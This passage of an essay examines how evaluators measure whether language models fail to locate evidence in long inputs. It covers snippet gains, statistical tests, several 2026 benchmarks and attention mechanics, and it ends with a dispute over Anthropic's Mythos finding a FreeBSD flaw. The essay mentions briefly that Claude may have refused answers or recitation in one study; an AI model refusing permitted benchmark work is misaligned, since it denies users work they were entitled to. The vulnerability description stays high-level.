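| | Full document | Snippet | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed | Estimated P(locate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 60% | 80% | 20 | 50% | 75% |
| Corrected for guessing | 20% | 60% | 40 | 50% | 33% |

Correcting for guessing doubles the gain and more than halves the estimate of how often the model found the passage. The share of failures that the snippet removes stays the same because guessing turns the same proportion of failures into correct answers in both conditions.

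A snippet gain can overstate a model's ability when the snippet itself makes guessing easier. For example, a model that cannot recognise bugs might be asked which of a program's hundred functions contains one. If it guesses at random, it will be right 1% of the time when shown the whole program and 50% of the time when shown a snippet with only the buggy function and one other. The gain is 49 points, but both scores are zero once corrected for guessing.

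### Counting the questions that switch

All of these formulas use average scores, which can hide changes in opposite directions. If a snippet fixes thirty answers out of a hundred and spoils ten, the gain is the same 20 points as if it fixed twenty and spoiled none. But the model may have needed something that the snippet left out to answer the ten spoiled questions. To find out, a tester has to compare the two conditions question by question.

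The usual method is McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that switch. Call the number that go from wrong to right *b* and the number that go from right to wrong *c*. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which uses the test to compare two ways of scoring the same sentences, gives the statistic as

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If changing the condition made no difference, questions would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When fewer than 25 questions switch, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, calculates the probability exactly by treating each switch as a fair coin toss.

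McCammon doesn't publish results for each quotation, but his totals limit what the counts can be, provided that both conditions used the same quotations. GPT-5 went from 86 correct attempts out of 90 to all 90, so four attempts switched to right and none to wrong. Four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so chance could easily explain GPT-5's gain. Flash-Lite went from 37 to 81. It failed only nine times with snippets, so at most nine attempts switched from right to wrong. Even if all nine did, 53 switched the other way, and the statistic is about 30. Dividing the counts by three, to allow for the three attempts at each quotation, still leaves it at about 9.

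Comparing the same questions also makes the test more sensitive. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

If questions that are hard in one condition also tend to be hard in the other, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra questions.

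Some questions will switch even if the prompt stays the same, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) reports a test of an agent that fills in forms and is supposed to stop if a case is deficient. Repeating the same evaluation produced 70 changes in the agent's behaviour in one setting and 77 in another. Changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so the variation in the overall score understated how many cases had changed.

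A tester should run the full-document condition at least twice and also count the answers that change between right and wrong across those runs. Suppose that rerunning the full document fixes ten answers out of a hundred and spoils ten, while the snippet fixes thirty and spoils ten. The ten answers spoiled with the snippet are no evidence that it left anything out, because rerunning the full document would have spoiled about as many.

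*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the error due to variation between reruns from the error due to the choice of questions. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the variation between reruns was usually larger once the models were compared on the same questions, so averaging several runs can greatly reduce the error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half of the problems have to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant if the tester runs each model once and doesn't pair their results by question. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, so the figures may differ for one model with two different inputs.

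Reruns cannot correct for an unlucky choice of questions. If McCammon had given GPT-5 a hundred attempts at each quotation, he would have measured its gain on those quotations very precisely but learned little more about its gain on others.

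## How much failure does narrowing remove on other tasks?

In McCammon's test, snippets removed between 76% and 100% of the six models' failures (the gain divided by the failure rate with the full document). The task was to find a quotation, which leaves a model little to do once it has the right sentences. Other tasks require more work after that, so narrowing may remove a smaller share of their failures.

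### Online discussions

*LongSocialBench* covers 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Twenty contributors wrote 1,462 four-option questions about them and recorded which comments each answer depends on.

One question is about a Hacker News thread on a macOS redesign that made windows harder to resize. A commenter proposes raising money for a billboard in Cupertino to tell Apple the redesign was a mistake, and ten people reply directly. The model has to count how many of them endorse the idea, push back or change the subject. This requires finding the ten replies in a long thread and classifying a joke about the billboard's wording as an endorsement. The correct counts are five, three and two, respectively.

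Eighteen models averaged 43.9% with the full discussion and 55.0% with the gold evidence, which the researchers call the "gold scope". The 11.1-point gain removed about a fifth of the failures. The share of failures removed varied little with model strength. It was 22% for six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 18% or 19% for each of three groups of open models.

The researchers' description of this condition doesn't make clear whether the models received only the relevant comments or the whole discussion with a note about where to look. In the second case, the input was still long, so any loss of performance caused by length would have remained.

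The researchers also tested models without the discussion. Models averaged 31.5% with only the options and 38.0% with only the question, compared with 25% for random guessing. The question-only score is not far below the 43.9% that models scored with the full discussion. Xia's recovered fraction accounts for what a model can answer without evidence. The full discussion added 5.9 points to the question-only score and the gold evidence added 17.0, so the recovered fraction is only 35%. This figure is rough because the researchers ran the question-only test on a subset of the questions.

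The earlier scores for Claude Opus 4.7, with and without correct labels on the comments, come from 510 of these questions. For the billboard question, a label would show whether a reply endorses the idea. The researchers asked the model to reason step by step in both cases. The table adds its score with neither the labels nor the request to reason step by step.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without labels | With labels |
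|---|---|---|
| Full discussion | 63.1% | 81.4% |
| Gold evidence | 66.7% | 98.6% |

The gold evidence removed only 10% of Opus's failures when the model had to judge the comments itself, but 92% of the failures that remained once it had the labels. A likely reason is that the same questions made both finding and judging the comments hard. If a question depends on thirty scattered comments, the model has to find and judge all thirty, and finding them all doesn't help if it misjudges three.

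The gain of 3.6 points therefore understates how often Opus had trouble locating comments. Under the two-step model, the scores without labels imply that it located the evidence 95% of the time (63.1/66.7), while the scores with labels imply 83% (81.4/98.6). Correcting for guesses lowers these estimates to 91% and 77%, but they still disagree. The gain from snippets can be small even when a model often fails to locate the evidence, if it would have got those questions wrong anyway.

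The 98.6% score shows that Opus can combine other people's judgements, but it is weak evidence of how well Opus makes its own. Once someone has picked out and labelled the ten replies, the billboard question only requires counting. A manual check of 50 errors that Opus made with the gold evidence suggests that judging was the main difficulty. In 60% of them, Opus had the right part of the discussion but applied the question's criterion wrongly. In the others, it misunderstood who was replying to whom, broke a counting rule or relied on superficial cues.

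Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. When a second contributor answered each question independently, the answer matched the author's 91% of the time, and the researchers dropped most of the questions that caused disagreement. Five graduate students new to the benchmark averaged 72.4% on a sample of 150 questions. But they had to read the full discussions, and even their lowest score, 70.0%, was well above the models' average with gold evidence.

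### Reports with charts and tables

In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided the help into smaller steps. Their benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which average 51 pages and mix text with charts and tables. They discarded questions that models could answer without the document. For each remaining answerable question, annotators marked the pages containing the evidence, outlined the relevant regions on those pages and wrote down the facts a reader should find there.

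Four models answered the questions with the full document and then with three levels of help:

1. **Pages:** the model received only the gold pages.
2. **Regions:** it also received the coordinates of the relevant regions, as text.
3. **Facts:** it also received the facts themselves, as text.

The facts helped all four models the most, and the regions hardly helped. With all three kinds of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.0% and Ministral3-8B, a small open model from Mistral, scored 78.6%. In the benchmark's main results, which used full documents, they scored 70.5% and 36.2%. If those are the right starting points, the help removed 73% of Sonnet's failures and 66% of Ministral's.

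Only the pages are a snippet in the usual sense. When the facts are supplied, an annotator has already done part of the model's work of using the pages by reading the number off the chart. Supplying the pages alone raised Sonnet's score by 4.1 points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, by 11.6 points. Measured against the same main results, these gains amount to 14% of Sonnet's failures and 24% of Qwen's.

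The large effect of the facts suggests that the models often had the right page but misread it. Feng and colleagues found the same when they reviewed nearly 200 wrong answers by hand. When a model had largely the right page and region but stated a wrong fact, 76.5% of the errors were misreadings of material such as tables, charts and scanned text.

Qwen gained more than Sonnet from the pages partly because it had more failures to remove, but the pages also removed a larger share of its failures. Qwen seems to have been worse at finding the pages itself. In the main test, models had to list the pages they relied on. Sonnet listed 90.1% of the gold pages and Qwen 77.0%, so Qwen missed more than twice as many. Feng and colleagues conclude that searching a long document holds weaker models back more. However, the lists are an imperfect measure of how well a model finds pages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4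 listed only 72.4% of the gold pages but answered 62.7% of the questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 51.4%. Either it used gold pages that it didn't list, or it could answer without some of them.

The regions may have helped so little because Feng and colleagues gave the coordinates as text and left the whole page in view, so a model still had to work out which part of the picture the numbers referred to. The models were not very precise about positions. With a full document, Sonnet drew two large boxes on one page that happened to include the right row of a table. With only the gold pages, it drew a smaller box around the wrong row. Cropping the page to the relevant region would be a better test of whether narrowing further helps.

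### When a search engine chooses the passages

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. But an outside search engine, not the model, does the retrieval in its title, choosing passages before the model sees anything.

The main test uses questions about news stories, and each question requires two to four facts from different articles. In the long-context condition, a model received every article that contained a needed fact, plus twenty others, about 58,000 tokens in total. In the search condition, a program used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to compare the question with 6,296 fragments from 609 articles, then gave the model the ten closest matches.

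The models did much worse with the shorter input. GPT-5 fell from 86% to 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 82% to 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 78% to 44%. Across 2,255 questions, the ten best-matching fragments included at least one needed fact 82% of the time but every needed fact only 19% of the time. In *LongSocialBench*, the models' average also fell, from 43.9% to 37.2%, when search programs picked the twenty best-matching comments. The programs had found only about a fifth of the comments that the answers depended on.

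Banerjee and colleagues warn that their two conditions are not matched. The search program had to find the right articles among 609. In the long-context condition, the model received about two dozen articles that were guaranteed to include the right ones, so in effect someone who knew the answers had already narrowed the collection.

They also ran a matched comparison on questions about scientific papers. A model received either eleven full papers or the three best-matching paragraphs from the same eleven. On the 38 answerable questions, all five models did better with the full papers, by 5 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. With a plain list of paragraphs, the models wrongly labeled 24% to 40% of these questions unanswerable, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers.

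These tests were small pilots. The news scores come from 50 questions, so GPT-5's 86% has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 93%, and the order of the three models is uncertain. The overall finding is better supported, because Banerjee and colleagues repeated the news test with three open models and 200 questions, and the models again scored lower in the search condition, by 13 to 36 points.

Their scoring is more informative about locating than the comparison is. They asked each model to give the line numbers that supported its answer, and counted the citations as correct only if they included every line the annotations required. These are the results with the long context:

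| Model | Correct answer | Every needed line cited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 40% | 28% |

Most of the correct answers came without complete evidence. A model may use a line without citing it, so the low scores don't prove that it failed to locate the rest. The search condition gives stronger evidence that models can answer without all the marked facts. The ten fragments included every needed fact for only 14 of the 50 questions, but GPT-5 answered 30 correctly, so it was right on at least 16 questions where a supposedly necessary fact was missing. It may have guessed, remembered the news, worked from part of the evidence or found the same information in another sentence. A correct answer on questions like these therefore doesn't show that the model located everything the annotators marked.

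Asking for line numbers also changed the answers. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 68% on the same articles when it didn't have to cite anything, so the request removed 44% of its failures without shortening the input. But in the larger test, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 54% when asked for line numbers.

### Fixing software

In software, the equivalent of gold evidence is telling a model which file or function contains the bug. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) did this with an agent, a language model that can search files, run code and revise its work. The agent received a description of a bug and the project's entire code, and had to write a fix that passed the project's tests. The researchers also told it the correct file, the correct function or other named piece of code, the bug's cause, or both the function and the cause.

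Giving the agent the correct location cut its token use by up to 39.2%. The location helped more when the bug report contained few clues about where to look. Explaining the cause could raise the success rate further than the location alone did. As with the labels in *LongSocialBench*, the model benefited from being told what the evidence meant as well as where it was.

These locations were hints rather than snippets, because the agent could still read the rest of the code. This makes sense for bug fixing, since a function often depends on code elsewhere, but it doesn't remove whatever performance is lost to long input.

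Hints from existing bug-finding programs were much less useful. Shi and colleagues tried six of these programs with three models, and the success rate fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 4.45 points. The agents could search for themselves, and they often reached the relevant code even when the hints were completely wrong.

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared correct locations with four other kinds of correct information. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs and feature requests from Python projects, the location was the second most useful. On two harder benchmarks it was fourth, behind a test that reproduces the problem, a record of the function calls leading to it, and the functions that the fix should call. The reproducing test was the most useful on every benchmark, but it had an advantage because the benchmarks use the same tests to decide whether a fix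 is correct.

*RGFL* (2026) reports how many failed repairs succeed when the system is given the correct location. The system works in fixed stages, choosing files, then parts of those files, then lines, before it writes a fix. It chose the wrong files in 28 cases, and supplying the right ones led to a successful fix in 14 (50%). Supplying the right parts of files led to a fix in 29 of 111 cases (26%), and supplying the right lines did so in 33 of 175 (19%).

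In all of these cases, the system had looked in the wrong place. If locating the bug had been the only problem, the system should have fixed nearly all of them once it was given the correct location. Some of the "wrong" places may have been acceptable, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place and the researchers compared the system's choice with the developers' own fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that require changes in several places, also describes this problem. It reports that agents can identify every file that needs changing and still write a fix that doesn't work.

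### Comparing the tasks

The table lists the results from which a share can be calculated. The three rows from Xia use F1 scores, so their shares are of missing F1 rather than of wrong answers.

| Task | Source | Model or system | Help supplied | Full document | With help | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps of reworded quotations | McCammon | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | About 20 sentences | 41.1% | 90.0% | 83% |
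| Questions on synthetic texts | Xia | Qwen2.5-14B | Gold evidence | 0.538 | 0.903 | 79% |
| Multi-step questions (2WikiMultiHopQA) | Xia | Gemma3-12B | Gold evidence | 0.537 | 0.783 | 53% |
| Repairs that began in the wrong file | *RGFL* | Staged repair system | Correct files | 0 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Reports with charts and tables | Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | Gold pages | 51.4% | 63.0% | 24% |
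| Online discussions | *LongSocialBench* | Average of 18 models | Gold evidence | 43.9% | 55.0% | 20% |
| Reports with charts and tables | Feng and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gold pages | 70.5% | 74.6% | 14% |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | Xia | Qwen2.5-14B | Gold evidence | 0.733 | 0.767 | 13% |

Narrowing removed most failures when the model only had to look something up, but about half or less when it also had to interpret comments, read charts, combine several facts or write a working fix.

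The data don't support a more precise rule. Most of the rows use different models, so the differences between them are not due to the tasks alone. Xia tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on two of the tasks and found shares of 79% and 13%, but his software may have cut the synthetic texts short, which would have inflated the 79%. Lookup tasks can also have low shares. On questions about news articles, Min and colleagues' oracle sentences recovered only 32% of the missing F1.

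The share can also be low for different reasons. In *LongSocialBench*, Opus often misjudged comments even when it had the right ones, whereas on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B rarely failed to locate the relevant text.

The share of failures that narrowing removes also depends on which questions a benchmark's creators keep. *WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 481 questions about incident reports and novels, and they require at least as much interpretation as those in *LongSocialBench*. One requires comparing two misunderstandings in a work of about 950,000 tokens, with the evidence for one about 9% of the way through and the evidence for the other after the 80% mark. The best of 18 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 75.3% of the available credit with the full documents. But Chen and colleagues had kept a question only if strong models could answer it when given the relevant passages. They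 don't report how the 18 systems would score with those passages, but strong systems should do well because of this selection. Narrowing could therefore remove a large share of the failures on *WILDTRACE*, even though its questions are mostly about interpretation.

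## Is the trouble finding the passage, or the length of the input itself?

A model may do better with a snippet because it could not find the passage in the full document, or because the snippet changed the input in other ways. As in McCammon's experiment, a snippet shortens the input and removes text that might mislead the model. It also brings the passage closer to the question. Any of these changes could raise the score even if the model had found the passage both times.

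Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by making the passage as easy to find as they could. They split each short problem into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt under its own heading, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval. They also made up a fourth task, which listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

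In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question, and accepted only word-for-word matches. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems correctly with 30,000 tokens of essays added to the input, the same number as without the essays. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The questions have four options, and correcting for guesses makes the fall steeper, from 51% to 19%. Mistral-7B, another small open model, copied 99% of the variable lists, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%.

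The copying shows that Llama could find the evidence when told to. It is weaker proof that Llama found it while answering, because in that run the model had to name an option immediately. Copying also sometimes failed. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Mistral copied only 68.5% of the MMLU problems.

### Whitespace, distance and masking

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with whitespace, which should distract a model less. They also put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence and question were adjacent. Finally, they returned to the original order and masked the filler. The model could then read only the evidence and the question, but the hidden tokens still counted toward the position numbers, so the two remained 30,000 tokens apart. The table gives the percentage points that Llama lost at 30,000 tokens.

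| Task | Score without filler | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before both | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

On MMLU, Llama lost about the same number of points with every kind of filler, so distracting text and distance seem to explain little of the loss. They explain much more on the variable sums, where the loss shrank from 85 points to 20 once the essays were gone and the evidence was next to the question. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

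The three closed models generally lost less, and their results were less consistent. Du and colleagues tested them with whitespace between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on the variable sums. Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude Sonnet (version 3.7 in the paper's text, 3.5 in its table) lost between 3 and 6 points on most tasks but 67.6 on MMLU.

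That last figure is unlikely to be an effect of length. It leaves Claude with 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have refused to answer or replied in a form the scoring program didn't recognise. Claude's results on the variable sums and HumanEval are also identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on closed models, because these sometimes refused to recite. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025.

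### Are whitespace and masking harmless?

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion that length alone lowers accuracy. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of *Lost in the Middle*.) Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random numbers, random words or copies of one sentence, then asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of this filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

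Masking therefore did harm that the filler itself did not. Liu attributes this to the long gap that masking creates in the position numbers, with nothing readable inside, which never occurs in training. Whitespace can also do harm. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% at 4,096 tokens with neutral text, and 36.0% at the same length with whitespace.

Du and colleagues' controls may therefore exaggerate the effect of length. But copying a number is much easier than solving a problem, and Liu did not test MMLU with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens. Liu accepts that length could still hurt reasoning.

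The claim about competition rests on a test in which Liu filled the text with sentences of the same form as the one that gave the river's code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But there were only 51 nouns to choose from, so at the longest length about fifty of the sentences gave the river a different code. Nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right, so a careful human reader would have failed too. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time, even though the surrounding sentences had the same form. The large losses therefore came from contradictions, and similar sentences alone did little harm in short texts.

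### Why length might matter

One proposed cause is that attention spreads over more tokens. For each token it processes, a model scores how relevant every earlier token is, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If the evidence has score *s* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, then

weight on the evidence = e^*s* / (e^*s* + Σ e^*s*ⱼ)

If the evidence is a single token whose attention score is 8 higher than that of every filler token, it gets 75% of the attention weight among 1,000 filler tokens but only 9% among 30,000. If its score is 12 higher, it still gets 84% among 30,000. Length therefore matters much less when a model scores the evidence far above the filler.

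Liu measured this weight in 126,473 trials on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The logarithm of the weight accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability a model lost on the right answer, depending on the model. The logarithm of the length accounted for only 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no probability until the weight fell to about 0.35, and then its losses rose steeply. But Liu observed the weights without changing them, so a low weight may accompany a failure without causing it. In texts without contradictions, the weight accounted for 2% to 10% of the variation.

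Another cause is that training texts contain few pairs of tokens that are far apart. In a text of *L* tokens, *L* − *i* pairs are *i* tokens apart. A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 neighbouring pairs but only one pair at the greatest distance, and only a quarter of all pairs are more than half the text apart. Short documents reduce this share further. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that it was under 20% in one widely used training collection.

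An and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on texts of up to about 4,000. Both learned to find hidden numbers at a given length after seeing that distance about the same number of times, even though their training texts differed in length. The researchers then changed how existing models number distant tokens, so that the models reused distances familiar from training. Without retraining, seven open models gained an average of 18 points on a test with four hidden numbers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only the numbering changed, not the text.

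The distance between words can also distort what a model attends to. Many models represent distance by rotating the vectors that attention compares, with some parts of each vector turning quickly and others slowly. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that the fast parts can reverse a preference. In the paper's illustration, the attention score from "country" to "France" is higher than the score from "country" to "chair" at one distance and lower at another. Rescaling the fast parts raised accuracy by up to 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B, again without retraining. These were the largest gains across 49 task settings. Weakening the fast parts also has a drawback, because models use them to tell neighbouring positions apart.

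Neither attention spreading over filler nor the distance between evidence and question can explain all of Du and colleagues' results. Llama lost accuracy even when the filler was masked and so received no attention. It also lost accuracy when the whitespace came before the evidence, which did not increase that distance.

Newer models that reason before answering may also reason less when the input is long. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each problem, leaving the problem itself complete. On 400 olympiad mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B's average reasoning length fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell by 20.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 2.5 points on the mathematics problems and did not fall on the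 science questions.

To check that the Shakespeare extract caused the early stopping, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without the extract and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the extract, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. McCammon's models, however, reasoned longer with the full transcript than with snippets, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain his results.

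### Encoding the position without using it

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, looked inside models for signs that they had located the relevant text. In one task, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B received 100 pairs of random codes and were asked for the partner of one code. In another, they received 30 documents and a question that only one document answered. At each layer, the researchers recorded the vector for the prompt's last token and trained a simple classifier to predict the position of the right pair or document from it.

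For the codes, the classifier at the best layer was almost always right, even when the model answered incorrectly. For the documents, it also beat the model, regardless of where the right document was. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell". The model answered correctly less often when the position was clearest at a later layer.

If encoding the position counts as locating the passage, the model located the passage in these cases but failed to use it. But the classifier's success shows only that the vector contains the position. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples to extract the position, and the model may have no way to do the same. The classifier also had an easier task, since it picked one of 100 positions while the model had to write out a long random code.

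Later experiments support part of the finding. Llama-3.1-8B could recite evidence that it failed to use, and in Liu's trials the weight on the evidence could shrink without disappearing. Locating a passage may therefore be a matter of degree, but in the two-step model a passage is either located or missed.

### When the passage never reaches the model

Sometimes the software cuts off part of a long text before the model processes it, as may have happened with Xia's synthetic texts. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured the effect on Laya, a small model that chooses between given options rather than writing text. By default, Laya's window holds 512 tokens, including the question, and the software drops anything after that.

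Khan and T placed a short decisive passage at different points in documents of 1,800 tokens. A version of Laya they had trained on longer documents was right 75.1% of the time when the passage began 400 tokens in. When the passage began 500 tokens in, beyond the end of the model's window, accuracy was 27.7%, about the same as guessing. With larger windows the drop came later in the document, which confirms that it happened because text beyond the window was cut off.

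Laya's confidence barely indicated whether the passage was missing. On average, Laya gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.82 without the passage and 0.87 with it.

Testers can cause the same problem themselves. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) shortened texts by removing the middle, a common way to study the effect of length. On BABILong, which scatters simple facts about people and objects through passages from old books, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 30.8% when only a quarter of the text remained. Fewer than 1% of the shortened texts still contained all the facts.

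### How large is the penalty in current models?

Arjmandi also shortened the same texts by removing only irrelevant material. The table compares the full texts with versions cut to a quarter of their length. In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of connections in a network and must identify which points are reachable from a given starting point. GraphWalks results are F1 scores.

| Model | BABILong, full | BABILong, a quarter | GraphWalks, full | GraphWalks, a quarter |
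|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 0.700 | 0.705 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 0.701 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 0.660 | 0.700 |

Only Haiku's and Sonnet's gains on BABILong are statistically significant. Cutting text from the input removes distraction and length together, so their combined effect was small for the two strongest models. Opus still failed more than a quarter of the BABILong questions, although Arjmandi describes it as already at its ceiling there. Something other than the removed text must have caused most of those failures.

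The test is limited because a quarter of the BABILong texts had no filler to remove, and the median input was only about 7,000 tokens for BABILong and 68,000 for GraphWalks.

Tests on longer inputs don't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of searching. The programmer Simon Willison reports that on OpenAI's test with eight hidden items, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Searching and length together therefore lowered its score by less than four points on that task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own report. A longer GraphWalks input contains more connections to search, so length alone may not have caused the decline.

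Larger falls occur with older models or more complicated tasks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. In *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), agents used tools to work through e-mails, spreadsheets and databases. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material and 14.7% with 256,000. But the agents also had to decide what to open, and they explored too little when there was more material. Opus 4.5 also has a context window of 200,000 tokens, so the software discarded earlier text when the input exceeded that limit.

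For the strongest models of late 2026, the length penalty appears small on tasks that mainly involve finding and copying. These results don't show how large it is for those models on hard reasoning. The closest evidence is from Rodionov and colleagues, who found losses from zero to about 20 points, but they tested models from earlier in 2026 or before.

### Separating the causes

A tester can separate the causes by changing the input in stages, with the same model and questions throughout.

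| Condition | What the model receives | What this stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | The document and the question | Nothing |
| Passage marked in place | The same document, with markers around the passage | Searching |
| Passage repeated | The full document, with a copy of the passage beside the question | Distance |
| Neutral filler | The passage beside the question, after unrelated text as long as the document | Distracting text |
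| Snippet alone | The passage and the question | Length |

Suppose a model scores 40%, 60%, 65%, 80% and 90% in these conditions. The snippet gain is 50 points: 20 from removing the search, 5 from removing distance, 15 from removing distracting text and 10 from removing length. The split depends partly on the order in which these are removed, because a distracting sentence may lower the score more when the passage is far away. The markers may also fail to guide the model, in which case some of the searching remains until the passage is repeated.

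The filler should be ordinary text, given how whitespace affected Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it should contain no answer to the question. For McCammon's quotations, a tester could use timestamped sentences from a meeting on another subject. The model would still have thousands of timestamps to choose from, but no filler sentence would resemble the quotation.

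## Can a snippet make a model look more capable than it is?

A snippet can make a model look more capable than it is by leaving out wrong answers that the model would otherwise have to rule out. For example, Flash-Lite got McCammon's question about grant funding for the opioid crisis wrong in five of nine attempts across three transcript formats. Each time it gave $9.4 billion, which appears in the transcript more often than the right figure. If a tester gave Flash-Lite only the sentence with the right figure, it could copy the one sum of money there without working out what the money was for.

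Questions that seem to need several steps can have similar shortcuts. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min and another group of colleagues examined HotpotQA, which supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two of them supposedly necessary. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that their former name was pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

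Min and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information across paragraphs. It still reached an F1 score of 67 out of 100, similar to systems of the time that could. A high score on such questions when a model is given only the gold evidence is therefore weak evidence of multi-step reasoning. Giving a model two paragraphs instead of ten can also make a shortcut easier to take, because two paragraphs usually contain fewer possible answers.

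When a tester picks one function out of a large program and asks about its security, the request also suggests that something is wrong with it. The tester may add hints about where to look. Both problems arose in an April 2026 dispute over how exceptional one of Anthropic's models was.

### Eight models out of eight

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. A function copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the data would fit.

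AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and fixing such flaws, replied that much of this skill was already widely available. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes the test behind that claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the flawed function and asked eight small or cheap models to assess its security, giving each a single request and no tools. All eight reported the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time.

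The models were also told that the function handled credentials that arrived over the network, and that the length of the data came from the same message. Both facts are true and useful to a code reviewer, but someone who already knew the flaw selected them. The second fact is half of the reason the code was unsafe, so the models only had to notice that nothing limited the length.

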